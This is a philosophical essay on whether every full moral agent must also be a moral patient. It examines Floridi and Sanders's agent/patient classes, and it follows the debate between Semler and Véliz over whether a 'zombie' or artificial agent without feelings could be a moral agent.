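# Whether full moral agency entails moral patiency

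## What does it mean to say that every moral agent is a moral patient?

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral consideration for its own sake. Philosophers also say that such a being has moral standing, or moral status. Competent adult humans are both agents and patients. Newborn babies are patients but not agents, and many philosophers say the same of bears, dogs and other animals. An agent that is not a patient is harder to picture, and Semler (2025) observes in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that people tend not to consider the possibility at all.

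The entailment claim is that every full moral agent must also be a moral patient. The separation claim is that there could be an agent-only being, meaning a full moral agent to which nobody owes anything. Both claims are easy to misread, because "agent", "patient" and "must" each have a weaker and a stronger sense.

### Agents, patients and welfare subjects

Full moral agency combines intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, moral understanding and responsibility. For example, suppose an adult finds a wallet on a train and hands it in. She does so on purpose, she has the concept of theft, she gives weight to the fact that the money belongs to somebody else, and she understands why that matters. She would have deserved blame if she had kept the wallet.

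The word "agent" also applies to things much simpler than moral agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, apply it to a bacterium that changes course to stay alive. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, uses a slightly stricter condition, that an agent must perform acts. People and dogs therefore qualify, but trees do not, because growing leaves is not an act. He adds that only people deliberate on reasons. Pursuing a goal therefore falls well short of moral agency. A bear that takes food from a campsite is conscious and knows what it wants, but, as Formosa and colleagues point out, it does not deserve blame for stealing.

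A low enough bar for moral agency settles the question. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders 2004) sets a very low one. An agent need only respond to stimuli, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which it changes state. If its actions can do good or evil, it is a moral agent, even without mental states, free will or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" and accept that it includes animals, organisations and software. An email filter that learns its owner's preferences can qualify. Most people would say that nobody owes an email filter anything, so on this usage there are many agents that are not patients, and the separation claim is true but uninteresting. The version worth arguing about concerns a being with every capacity the woman on the train has. Semler finds that philosophers have meant at least eight different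 things by moral agency, including having obligations, being open to praise and blame, and being answerable to others. Some of these can occur without others, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to full moral agency.

A bear is a good example of a moral patient. Torturing it for fun would be wrong because of what it does to the bear, which feels pain and has something to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Outside utilitarianism, philosophers usually add that anyone who mistreats such a being without justification not only does something wrong but also wrongs that being. Smashing a neighbour's car is wrong too, but it wrongs the neighbour rather than the car. Some philosophers have viewed animals in the same way as the car. Kant thought that people should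 avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other people. On that view, people have a reason to be kind to the bear, but the bear itself has no moral status.

Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, defines a welfare subject as something with a good of its own, so that its existence can go well or badly for it. Colic is bad for a newborn, for example, even though the newborn has no opinion about its life and no plans for the colic to disrupt. *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) treats newborns as a test for every theory of welfare, and argues that a theory that gets them wrong may be one to reject, even if its author meant it only for adults. Nothing can go well or badly for a car engine itself. People say that regular oil changes are good for it, but Bruckner reads this as shorthand for keeping the engine fit for the purposes of the people who built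 it.

Philosophers disagree about which beings are welfare subjects. The default position is that a welfare subject must be sentient, that is, capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Bruckner argues that plants also qualify, because they maintain and renew themselves in response to their surroundings. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, holds that being a welfare subject just is being conscious. Lee also reports that nearly everyone agrees that being a welfare subject is enough for moral standing, while philosophers disagree about whether it is necessary.

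### Five ways to relate the two classes

Floridi and Sanders began their paper by treating agents and patients as two classes and asking how they might overlap. The 2011 reprint of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines the class of agents, A, as everything that can in principle be a source of moral action, and the class of patients, P, as everything that can in principle receive it. The two classes could be related in five ways.

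| Relation | What it says | Room for an agent-only being? |
|---|---|---|
| A and P coincide | All agents are patients, and all patients are agents | No |
| A is a proper subset of P | All agents are patients, but some patients are not agents | No |
| P is a proper subset of A | All patients are agents, but some agents are not patients | Yes |
| A and P partly overlap | Some beings are both, some only agents, some only patients | Yes |
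| A and P are disjoint | Nothing is both | Yes |

They call the view that all and only moral agents are moral patients the standard position. Formosa and colleagues explain that, on this view, only moral agents can be patients because only they have more than instrumental value, which they have in virtue of being persons or fully autonomous. Philosophers commonly ascribe this view to Kant. On the non-standard position, all agents are patients, but some patients are not agents. This position gained its following through animal and environmental ethics, where writers argued that a being can have morally weighty interests without being able to deliberate about morality.

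The two camps have argued for decades about whether the bear belongs in P, with defenders of the standard position leaving it out and their opponents including it. Both sides accept that every member of A is also a member of P, so nobody had to defend the entailment claim in the debate about animals. Himma writes that moral agents are "usually, if not always, moral patients", which Formosa and colleagues quote as typical. Some philosophers do more than assume the link. *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon 2019) describes an "Organic View" on which being a moral patient is a condition of being a moral agent, and rejects that condition.

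Two ordinary cases rule out three of the relations in the table. A competent adult is both an agent and a patient, so the classes are not disjoint. A bear or an infant, if it has standing and is not a moral agent, rules out the two relations on which every patient is an agent. The non-standard position and partial overlap remain, and they differ only in whether any agent is not a patient.

### The pure agent

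Floridi and Sanders discuss that difference for about a paragraph. They describe disjoint classes as possible but "utterly unrealistic". (Formosa and colleagues apply the phrase to agent-only beings in general, which is slightly stronger than the original claim.) Floridi and Sanders consider the other two relations that allow agent-only beings only slightly more promising, since each requires a "pure agent", a supernatural being that, like Aristotle's God, affects the world but can never be affected by it. They say such a being would be irrelevant in the moral game and that it is unclear how it could help guide human conduct.

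The comparison is sound as a remark about Aristotle. *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents* explains that natural and artificial agents in Aristotle's scheme have potentiality, an openness to the action of other agents, so every agent except the prime unmoved mover is also a patient. But a patient in this sense is anything that undergoes something, such as a stone warmed by the sun. Being a moral patient requires more, and the argument from unaffectability depends on conflating the two senses.

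Something can be affected without being harmed. In Bruckner's example, a hammer shatters a rock, which affects the rock drastically, but nothing bad has happened to it because the damage doesn't matter to the rock. Harming someone also differs from wronging them. A runner who wins fairly sets back the runner-up's hopes but does her no wrong. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary, and never acts on it or reveals having read it, seems to wrong the friend without affecting her at all. If that is right, even a being that nothing could affect might have moral standing. Many believers have thought that God cannot suffer or change, but that people still owe God worship.

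An agent-only being therefore need not be beyond all influence, as Aristotle's God is. It could listen to evidence, change its mind, lose an arm, or break down permanently, as long as none of this harmed or wronged it. Floridi and Sanders can hardly deny this, since their own criteria require an agent to respond to stimuli by changing its state. The pure agent they describe, which nothing can affect, would fail that test. Their companion paper, *Artificial Evil*, stresses how interactive the process is and remarks that "reagent" would be a better word for the patient. If anything that others can act upon were a patient, every agent they recognise would be one by definition, and the entailment claim would be true but empty. Their official definition, however, covers only entities acted upon *for good or evil*. On that definition, a being could be affected by others even if nothing counted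 as good or evil done to it.

The complaint about irrelevance is no stronger. A being that nobody could wrong might still wrong others by breaking a promise or taking a bribe, and it could also tell the truth when a lie would have been easier. The people around it would have to decide whether to trust it and whether to blame it, and these are practical moral questions. Only questions about what they owed *it* would no longer arise. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a future machine with a limited form of moral agency and no consciousness might be in this position.

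### How strong is the "must"?

"Every moral agent is a moral patient" can be read as any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that every known moral agent has also been a moral patient. This might be a reliable pairing without being a logical necessity, as it is with hearts and kidneys in animals. A stronger claim is that the laws of nature rule out an agent that is not a patient. This would be true if, for example, no physical system could acquire moral understanding without also coming to feel, just as nothing with mass can reach the speed of light. The strongest claim is that such a being is impossible in the way that a debtor without a creditor is. Anyone who described one would either contradict themselves or leave out something that follows from the nature of agency or of moral standing.

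A different kind of counterexample would refute each version. Only an actual agent that is not a patient would refute the claim about known cases. The claim from natural law is false if the laws of nature allow such a being, even if none ever exists. The necessity claim is false if such a being is possible at all, even if our physics forbids it. A story that merely sounds coherent is evidence of possibility, but not always good evidence. The entailment claim is the necessity claim, and the separation claim is its denial. Floridi and Sanders's diagram does not distinguish these versions. If A and P contain only beings that actually exist, agents may well be a subset of patients even though the separation claim is true. When Floridi and Sanders write that even disjoint classes are possible but unrealistic, they seem to be judging the world as they know it.

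The human moral agents we know are all moral patients, but they also have much else in common. They feel pain and pleasure, their lives go well or badly for them, they govern themselves by reasons, and they and the people around them hold one another to account. Any of these features might be what gives them moral standing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously (2024)*, a report on the moral status of AI systems, describes two possible routes to moral patiency, one through consciousness and one through agency. Some philosophers think consciousness alone is not enough, and many deny that agency counts for anything without consciousness. According to the report, it is very plausible and widely accepted that the two together are sufficient. Since an adult human has both, nearly every theory counts her as a moral patient, so her case doesn't help us tell which theory is right.

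Familiar cases can be sorted by whether they have feeling and whether they have full moral agency. Adult humans have both. Bears and infants have feeling but not full moral agency. Rocks, screwdrivers and toasters, Semler's examples of things that are neither agents nor patients, have neither. There is no uncontroversial example of a full moral agent without feeling. Bears and infants show that a being can have moral standing without moral agency, but they don't show whether agency could bring standing by itself. Testing that would require a full moral agent without feeling, so more human cases wouldn't help. Semler grants that it seems intuitive to make patiency a condition of agency, but says there is no immediately obvious reason behind the intuition. The pattern of familiar cases would be enough to produce the intuition, whether or not there is a reason for it.

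### What each side has to show

If examples cannot settle the matter, arguments have to. An informative argument for the entailment claim needs a link, some feature F that joins agency to standing:

1. Necessarily, every full moral agent has F.
2. Necessarily, everything that has F is a moral patient.
3. So, necessarily, every full moral agent is a moral patient.

Suppose, as in Semler's example, that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral patiency, and that it is also necessary for moral agency. Then all moral agents are moral patients. The argument is valid, but it doesn't need the assumption that sentience is necessary for moral patiency. The conclusion would still follow if plants or rivers could have moral standing without feeling anything. Semler accepts the logic but rejects the premise that moral agency requires sentience.

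An argument for the separation claim also turns on a single feature, N, but the feature has to stand in different relations to agency and standing:

1. Necessarily, every moral patient has N.
2. Possibly, some full moral agent lacks N.
3. So, possibly, some full moral agent is not a moral patient.

Formosa and colleagues reason this way, with consciousness as N. They propose that a being can be a patient only if it can consciously register that its interests are doing well or badly, and they explore the idea that some moral agency might not require consciousness. They acknowledge that the first claim needs more defence than they give it. Their second premise concerns only a limited kind of agency, so even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not apply to full moral agents.

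The two arguments need different kinds of premises. The defender of entailment needs only one feature that links agency to patiency, but the link must hold for every possible agent, however strange. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not be sentient, then sentience is not that link, but the entailment claim may still be true because another feature could be. The defender of separation has to exclude all such links at once. The premise "every moral patient has N" is meant to do this, and it is a strong premise because it implies that nothing could give moral standing to a being that lacked N.

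An argument that links agency to patiency through a feature F can look sound and still fail in two ways. First, the term for F may change its meaning between the premises. Anything that pursues a goal can be said to have "interests" in the loose sense in which an engine has an interest in clean oil, and anything that has interests in the sense in which an infant has them is plausibly a moral patient. It doesn't follow that anything that pursues a goal is plausibly a moral patient, because the two senses differ. "Autonomy" has the same problem. Floridi and Sanders use it for the ability to change state without a stimulus, while most moral philosophers use it for the capacity to govern one's conduct by reasons and values that one accepts on reflection. Second, the argument may support a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If agents have F only as a matter of natural law, then the conclusion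 that they are patients also holds only as a matter of natural law, even if the connection between F and moral standing is necessary.

Philosophers have proposed four main links between moral agency and moral patiency. The first is feeling. Perhaps nobody can really grasp moral reasons without the capacity to suffer and enjoy, and a being that can suffer is a patient. The second is that a being that acts on its own goals or desires perhaps thereby has interests, and so a welfare that others must take into account. The third, rooted in Kant's thought about rational nature, is that the capacity to govern oneself by reasons perhaps deserves respect in its own right, in which case the basis of patiency is simply part of agency. The fourth is accountability. Perhaps a being that owes things to others and must answer to them is, for that reason, owed something by them.

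### Two readings of "patient"

Even when everyone agrees about the facts, whether every moral agent is a moral patient can depend on whether "moral patient" is defined in terms of welfare. A being has moral standing if there are reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, those reasons might concern its well-being or something else about it, such as its autonomy. The distinction hardly arises for utilitarians, because they count only welfare, and a being without welfare adds nothing to the total. On other views it matters a good deal. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that some possible individuals are not welfare subjects but have autonomy that merits respect.

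A being of this sort might sit on a town council, where she weighs arguments, forms judgements about what is just, and votes accordingly. She has no pleasures or pains, and nothing can make her existence go better or worse. After long thought, she votes against a bill, and a colleague secretly alters her ballot. He has plainly cheated the town, but whether she is a moral patient depends on what "patient" means. If it means "welfare subject", she is an agent but not a patient, because nobody can harm her. If it means "being to which others owe anything at all", the answer depends on whether the colleague owed it to her to let her decision stand. Someone who thinks he did will call her a patient, and so will not see her as a counterexample to the claim that every moral agent is a moral patient.

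The broader reading is the one that fits the definition of moral standing, and it makes it harder to defend the view that moral agency can exist without moral patiency. A defender would have to show both that a moral agent could exist without a welfare and that nobody would owe such an agent honesty, a fair hearing, or noninterference with her vote.

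## Does moral agency require the capacity to feel?

If only sentient beings can be moral agents, and sentience is enough for moral standing, then every moral agent is also a moral patient.

The claim about standing is the easier one to defend. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, imagines a robot gardener whose owner treats it so badly when its weeding disappoints her that it shows convincing signs of distress. Whether she is wronging the robot seems to depend on whether it really is in distress. If it is, she has a reason to stop that is unrelated to the garden. The argument needs only the claim that a being with both feelings and full moral agency has standing, which nearly every theory accepts. It does not depend on whether feelings give animals standing too. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in showing that a moral agent must be able to feel.

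Philosophers often argue instead that a moral agent must be *conscious*, which is a weaker requirement than sentience. A conscious being might see colours and hear voices without any of it feeling good or bad. If agency required only consciousness, the councillor could experience the debate and still have no pleasures or pains. The argument would then need the further claim that any experience at all gives a being moral standing. Most defenders of the requirement, however, appeal to pain, guilt, shame or sympathy, so their arguments, if they work, show that an agent must be sentient.

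### Why an agent might have to feel

The "Organic View" that Tollon rejects comes from Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008). It holds that a moral agent needs "empathic rationality", which seems to mean reasoning informed by a feel for what others are going through, and that only a sentient being can exercise it. A computer could hold any amount of information about people and still lack it. The view also holds that sentience requires the kind of self-organisation and self-maintenance found in living things. The claim that moral agency entails moral patiency doesn't depend on this biological claim. If someone built a silicon robot that really could suffer, the biological claim would be false, but moral agency might still require feeling.

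Torrance grants that the organic view may be wrong and asks only that people working on machine ethics take it seriously. By 2013 he was more cautious about agents than about patients. He wrote that thinking of a being as conscious goes together with thinking of it as having moral worth, at least as a patient and "maybe" as a full agent.

Himma starts from the ordinary conditions for holding someone accountable. A moral agent must choose freely, unlike a man who is helpless with rage because someone injected him with a drug. It must also know right from wrong, which involves having concepts such as "obligatory", grasping basic principles, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions explicitly requires experience, but he thinks they presuppose it because praise and censure are rational responses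 only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

This argument seems to conflate whether a being deserves blame with whether blaming it achieves anything. Historians blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame. The tyrants once could, so they are not counterexamples to Himma's view, but they do suggest that blame can be accurate even when it has no effect on the person blamed. Its accuracy depends on whether the being could understand what it was doing, which the other arguments address more fully.

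Raffaele Rodogno, in a 2016 chapter on robots and morality, argues that the concept of wrongness depends on feeling. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes his approach as neo-sentimentalist. Roughly, to judge an act wrong is to judge that certain emotions, such as guilt or anger, are a fitting response to it, so nobody can use the concept properly without having mastered those emotions. Rodogno compares wrongness with redness, using the example of a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can sort tomatoes from limes and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she cannot grasp how colours connect with moods like calm and tiredness, because those connections depend on how colours look. On Rodogno's view, a being without moral emotions would have the same trouble grasping wrongness.

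Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the fullest argument that moral agency requires the capacity to feel. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experience. It would give to charity, stand up for vulnerable people, and betray its friends, all without sympathy or remorse. Véliz agrees that we can conceive of a creature with these effects on the world. But hurricanes also affect the world without being moral agents, and she thinks the idea of a zombie as a moral agent is incoherent.

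On Véliz's view, a being must be able to feel in order to value anything, and must value things in order to act for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing, to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what she is complaining about. She also doubts that its goals are its own, because it cannot feel that it approves of them. At most, its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

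### Acting without experience

Semler replies to Véliz by taking each of the capacities that make up moral agency in turn and asking whether it has to involve experience. Véliz and Alison Hills supervised the thesis in which Semler developed this argument, and Hills's account of understanding plays a large part in it.

Semler accepts that a moral agent needs *access consciousness*, which means that information in its mind is available for things like memory and reasoning. She denies that it also needs phenomenal consciousness. A philosophical zombie has the first but not the second, since it has no experiences. Some philosophers already count corporations as moral agents, although a corporation has no experiences of its own. But a corporation includes conscious people, and Semler is looking for an agent with no phenomenal consciousness in any of its parts.

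On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler chooses mundane examples of these states. Kaitlyn believes Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to have this belief. Thea wants a marker so she can write on the whiteboard. Ambre intends to raise her arm, and the arm may feel heavy, but the intention doesn't feel like anything. Drivers press the brake many times on a familiar route without experiencing each press.

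This is persuasive about belief and intention. The leading theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causal role, and none of these definitions refers to experience. Semler says in her thesis that once we have found mental states without experience, we can imagine an entity that has only such states. But Kaitlyn, Ambre and the drivers are all conscious people. The fact that some of their mental states are unfelt doesn't show that all of an entity's mental states could be. A critic might reject Semler's inference by holding that an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind.

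Desire is a harder case because some philosophers think that wanting something involves enjoying the prospect of getting it. Semler objects that pleasure is an effect of satisfying a desire, and effects are distinct from their causes. This does not settle the matter, because a defender of the pleasure theory can reply that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. A glass's fragility is distinct from its shattering, but a glass that cannot break is not fragile. Likewise, on this view, a being that cannot feel pleasure has no desires. Semler has a stronger argument when she appeals to the more popular account, on which a desire is whatever state combines with belief to produce action. On that account, a zombie has desires and can act on them. Anyone who thinks that wanting must be able to feel like something will disagree with her about desire, before any question about morality arises.

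### Moral concepts

Toddlers can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts. For her, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which can be demanding. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention.

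Many concepts seem to require no particular experience. A person can know what sandpaper is without having touched any. Semler adds in her thesis that a person who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief. Even with pain, which looks like the difficult case, people constantly apply the concept to others whose pain they do not feel. A being that knew everything about pain except what it feels like would know that creatures in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations and how to meet them.

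Semler answers Rodogno in the same spirit. She argues that the blind woman plainly has the concept of red, even if some inferences are beyond her, because nobody has a complete grasp of any concept. The woman could also learn that blue makes people calm, or work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Both points seem right. Rodogno also argues that people need emotions during their moral development to grasp what wrongness is. Semler replies that a being could acquire the concept in other ways, from examples or explicit definitions. The entailment claim also concerns every possible agent, so even if human children cannot learn what "wrong" means without going through guilt and indignation, other agents may be able to.

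Semler's remaining reply to Rodogno is weaker. She argues that a zombie would use moral concepts just as humans do because it is functionally identical to a human. It would certainly use the *words* as humans do, but Rodogno can still question whether it means the same thing by them. The blind woman's colour words refer to colours because she shares them with sighted neighbours. If nobody had ever seen anything, people with frequency detectors would have the concept of a frequency, but it is much less clear that they would have the concept of red. Similarly, a lone zombie might get the meaning of "wrong" from the humans around it, but zombies on a planet without humans could not. If Rodogno is right about what wrongness is, they might mean something else by the word.

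### Responding to reasons

Responsiveness to moral reasons, as Semler describes it, begins with noticing the facts that matter. For example, Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He might notice the bystander without counting the injury as a reason against the short path, so recognising a reason is a further step. He must also be able to act differently because of the reasons he recognises. A woman dividing money between two people, for example, would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other.

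None of this obviously requires feeling. People often learn that someone is in pain by being told, and a being that felt nothing might recognise pain from its neural signs. The zombie on the woman's foot passes every test of this kind. It moves because she says it is hurting her, and it would have stayed where it was if moving had meant treading on a baby. Véliz's doubt must therefore be about whether the woman's pain *matters* to the zombie, which such tests cannot detect. Véliz writes that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull.

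Semler accepts that people usually feel the pull of reasons, and that feelings often make their decisions quicker and more accurate. But people also make good decisions in a detached frame of mind, and sometimes they have to decide against their feelings. Fear and frustration can lead soldiers to do terrible things, which is why the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers. Semler says that if someone made a series of sensible moral decisions and we discovered that no feelings had influenced them, we would not conclude that the person had been unresponsive to reasons. That is plausible, but the person we are imagining has presumably felt the pull of reasons at other times.

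Some of Véliz's other arguments concern programming rather than feeling. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might instruct it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children, and if the programmer added an exception for vaccines, it would fail in some other unforeseen case. Véliz concludes that such a system follows proxies for moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves. She predicts that only something sentient will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. Even if she is right about machines, her prediction cannot apply to the zombie, which by definition handles ethical problems exactly as well as a human does and so can tell when to let a child cry. Semler's agent doesn't need to follow a set of rules either.

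Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that design and deploy them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we hold responsible, but it isn't evidence about what moral agency requires. Besides, a company that built a genuine moral agent might share responsibility for the agent's actions, as an employer can for those of its staff.

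### Understanding pain without having felt it

A person could weigh moral reasons correctly by looking everything up and still have no idea why they are reasons. Semler therefore treats understanding as a separate capacity. Wallach and Vallor describe moral agents as having a rich, embodied understanding of the whole fabric of moral life, but Semler thinks few humans would meet that standard. She prefers a list of abilities from Hills. Suppose a nurse tells a patient's employer about his illness, and this is wrong because he told her in confidence. According to Hills, someone who understands why it is wrong can do the following:

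- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude, from the fact that the patient spoke in confidence, that the nurse acted wrongly;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a lawyer who gossips about a client;
- give the right explanation on learning that the nurse acted wrongly;
- give the right explanation in the lawyer's case too.

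These are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new situations. It is hard to see what feeling would add to them in the case of a breach of confidence. Pain is the harder case, because the explanation of why it is wrong to hurt people refers to a feeling.

Véliz thinks moral agents need only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like; they need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. With that basic sense, an agent can run what Véliz calls an internal moral lab, imagining what an action would do to somebody and feeling pained or glad in response. The zombie can predict the consequences of an action as well as anyone, but it feels nothing about them.

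Semler doubts that so little experience could produce moral understanding. Mel has been sad, but a person with depression could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression because of it. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. A man can understand the moral significance of what women go through at work, and saying that he can't would excuse him too easily. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler concludes that the understanding in these cases doesn't come from extrapolating from the agent's own experience. She cites Lidal Dror's work on oppression, which argues that what matters is *that* somebody was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like.

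These examples are good objections to the view that understanding requires similar experiences, but Véliz doesn't hold that view. Mel, the man at work and the people who worry about octopuses have all been in pain at some time, and Véliz can say that this is why they understand. They have no idea what an octopus's pain is like, but they know what it is for a feeling to be bad. Similarly, someone who has seen only a few colours is better placed to understand that bees see others than someone who has never seen anything. The octopus example shows that a being can understand suffering after experiencing only a small and unrepresentative sample of it, which leaves open whether a being that has never suffered could understand it too.

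Semler anticipates this objection and admits that she hasn't shown that understanding is possible without any consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why it isn't enough to know, simply as a fact, that pain is bad, and why a little acquaintance with pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly.

The demand is a strong one when applied to morality more broadly, because much wrongdoing causes no pain. The nurse's patient may never find out that she talked, and the man who altered the councillor's ballot did not hurt her. Having once burned a hand on a stove doesn't seem to help anyone see why these acts were wrong. If the zombie can understand that without having felt pain, it fails to understand only one part of morality. That part is large, though, and someone who failed to understand cruelty would be a strange example of a competent moral agent.

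Understanding why pain is bad is different from understanding why it is wrong to cause it. Pain is bad because of how it feels. Anybody who has felt it knows this, but most people can say very little more about it. The zombie can say that creatures in pain want it to stop, but this leaves out the feeling that makes them want it. A cook who has never been able to taste or smell doesn't, in one sense, understand why rancid butter is disgusting. He does understand that he shouldn't serve it, because his guests would find it disgusting, they trust him, and he could easily throw it away. The zombie may be in the cook's position. It has to learn that pain is bad from the testimony and behaviour of those who feel it. After that, it can work out who has wronged whom, how badly, and what would make up for it. Semler's own zombie does much of this. It harms someone, knows and can explain why this was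 wrong, and offers compensation for the injuries.

The comparison gives Semler some support, but it has the same limitation as her own examples. The cook cannot taste butter, but he has felt cold, boredom and toothache, and can think of disgust as something like those. The zombie has no unpleasant experience to use as a model. No ordinary human example avoids this problem, because the people in such examples have all felt something.

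Psychologists and philosophers have looked for evidence in people who lack certain feelings. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person feels, from affective empathy, which involves feeling it too. In the research Semler reports, psychopaths have high cognitive and low affective empathy, while autistic people have the opposite pattern. Aaltola infers that moral agency requires affective empathy. Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Semler thinks there are other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it, in which case they are bad moral agents. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they have other problems governing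 their own behaviour.

The evidence falls short even if neither explanation is right. Psychopaths can feel pain, so they have at least some sense of what it is like. If they still fail to understand morality, then acquaintance with pain is not sufficient for moral understanding. Véliz accepts this and suggests that an agent may also need moral emotions, or sensitivity to pain above some threshold. Only a being without any feelings could show whether acquaintance with pain is *necessary*.

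### Can a being that feels nothing care?

Even a being that understood morality perfectly might not be motivated to act on it. Véliz follows Hume, who held that beliefs cannot motivate moral action without sentiments or passions. She also quotes David Shoemaker, who argues that all options would be equal for a being that cannot feel, and so cannot care.

Semler replies that if moral motivation needed feelings, this would conflict with the widespread rejection of psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit. But Véliz can reject egoism and still hold that moral motivation always comes from feeling. A woman who feels sympathy for a lost child and walks him home is acting from a feeling, but her aim is to get him home. Kantians are more serious opponents, as Semler also notes, because they think that reason alone can move an agent to do its duty. Anyone who defends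 the entailment claim with Hume's premise has to refute this long-standing view. Kantians do, however, have their own reasons for thinking that every moral agent has standing.

Semler's better reply is that her agent can have desires, including the desire that other people be well off. It might even be less selfish than humans, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying its desires. If she is right about what desires are, the zombie can prefer some options to others. When it meets the lost child, it gives up its walk, takes him to the address he remembers, and tries the police when nobody answers the door. Both philosophers draw on Hume here. The theory of desire that Semler uses is called Humean because it defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action, while Véliz takes from Hume the idea that what moves people is something they feel.

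Whether the zombie *values* the child's safety depends on the same choice. If valuing something means ranking it above other things, acting accordingly and persisting when this is difficult, the zombie does value it. If valuing also involves a feeling, the zombie doesn't, but Véliz then needs a separate argument that moral responsibility requires the felt kind. Suppose two firefighters, a human and a zombie, go back into a burning house for the same man. Each goes because the man will otherwise die, and each would have stayed outside if the house had been empty. The human is frightened for him, and the zombie isn't. We might well prefer the human as a friend, and Semler herself thinks the differences between such agents and humans could affect which decisions people should hand over to the agents. But it would be odd to say that the zombie deserves no credit, or that it could not have been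 at fault if it had stayed outside for a trivial reason.

Some philosophers would say that moral agency requires the capacity to feel. Semler concedes that her argument won't convince anyone whose theory of responsibility gives emotions a central place, as Shoemaker's and P. F. Strawson's do. Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires phenomenal consciousness of any kind. Neil Levy thinks only access consciousness matters, and Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies*, argues against him on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds.

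### What the link would deliver

Semler claims that if we built a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent, as far as they go without consciousness, it would meet the standards for moral agency. She also makes a more modest claim, that she has shifted the burden of proof, so her opponents must now identify a capacity that the robot lacks or explain why it has some capacity only in an inferior form. Her arguments support only the modest claim. They leave the first link unproven, but they don't prove that an agent without feelings is possible. On the understanding of pain in particular, Semler makes that possibility plausible but doesn't establish it.

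If moral agency does require the capacity to feel, every full moral agent has the moral standing of a being that can suffer, and others must take its pains and pleasures into account. It would not follow that they must also respect its judgement or choices for their own sake. That capacity would therefore not explain why it is wrong to alter a councillor's ballot if the councillor never finds out or minds.

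Véliz's argument about understanding also falls short of the entailment claim. She argues that an agent must know from experience what pain is like, but someone could keep that knowledge after losing the capacity to feel. Imagine a judge who has an ordinary life until the age of fifty, when an illness permanently removes her capacity to feel anything good or bad. She still sees and hears, and her memory is intact, including her memory of what pain was like. If ignorance of pain was the zombie's only defect, then the judge can still be a moral agent, although she is no longer sentient. To exclude her, a defender of the entailment has to rely on the argument about motivation, that an agent needs feelings *now* in order to care about anything.

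Even if moral agents need not be able to feel, agency might still bring moral standing in some other way. Semler says that nonconscious moral agents might not be moral patients if moral patients have to be conscious, but she notes that some philosophers, such as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, deny that they do. On a view like theirs, she writes, nonconscious artificial moral agents would have some moral status and some rights. People could then wrong the zombie firefighter, even though it would be a moral agent that had never felt anything. The desires that send it back into the house might also give it interests that others could help or frustrate.

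## Does a moral patient have to be conscious?

The zombie firefighter is an agent-only being if it is a moral agent and nothing unconscious has moral standing. The usual argument for the separation claim combines these two premises. Semler makes the first premise plausible but doesn't prove it. The second is more popular. Shepherd reports in *Non-human moral status* that a significant majority of philosophers and bioethicists seem to accept it in some form.

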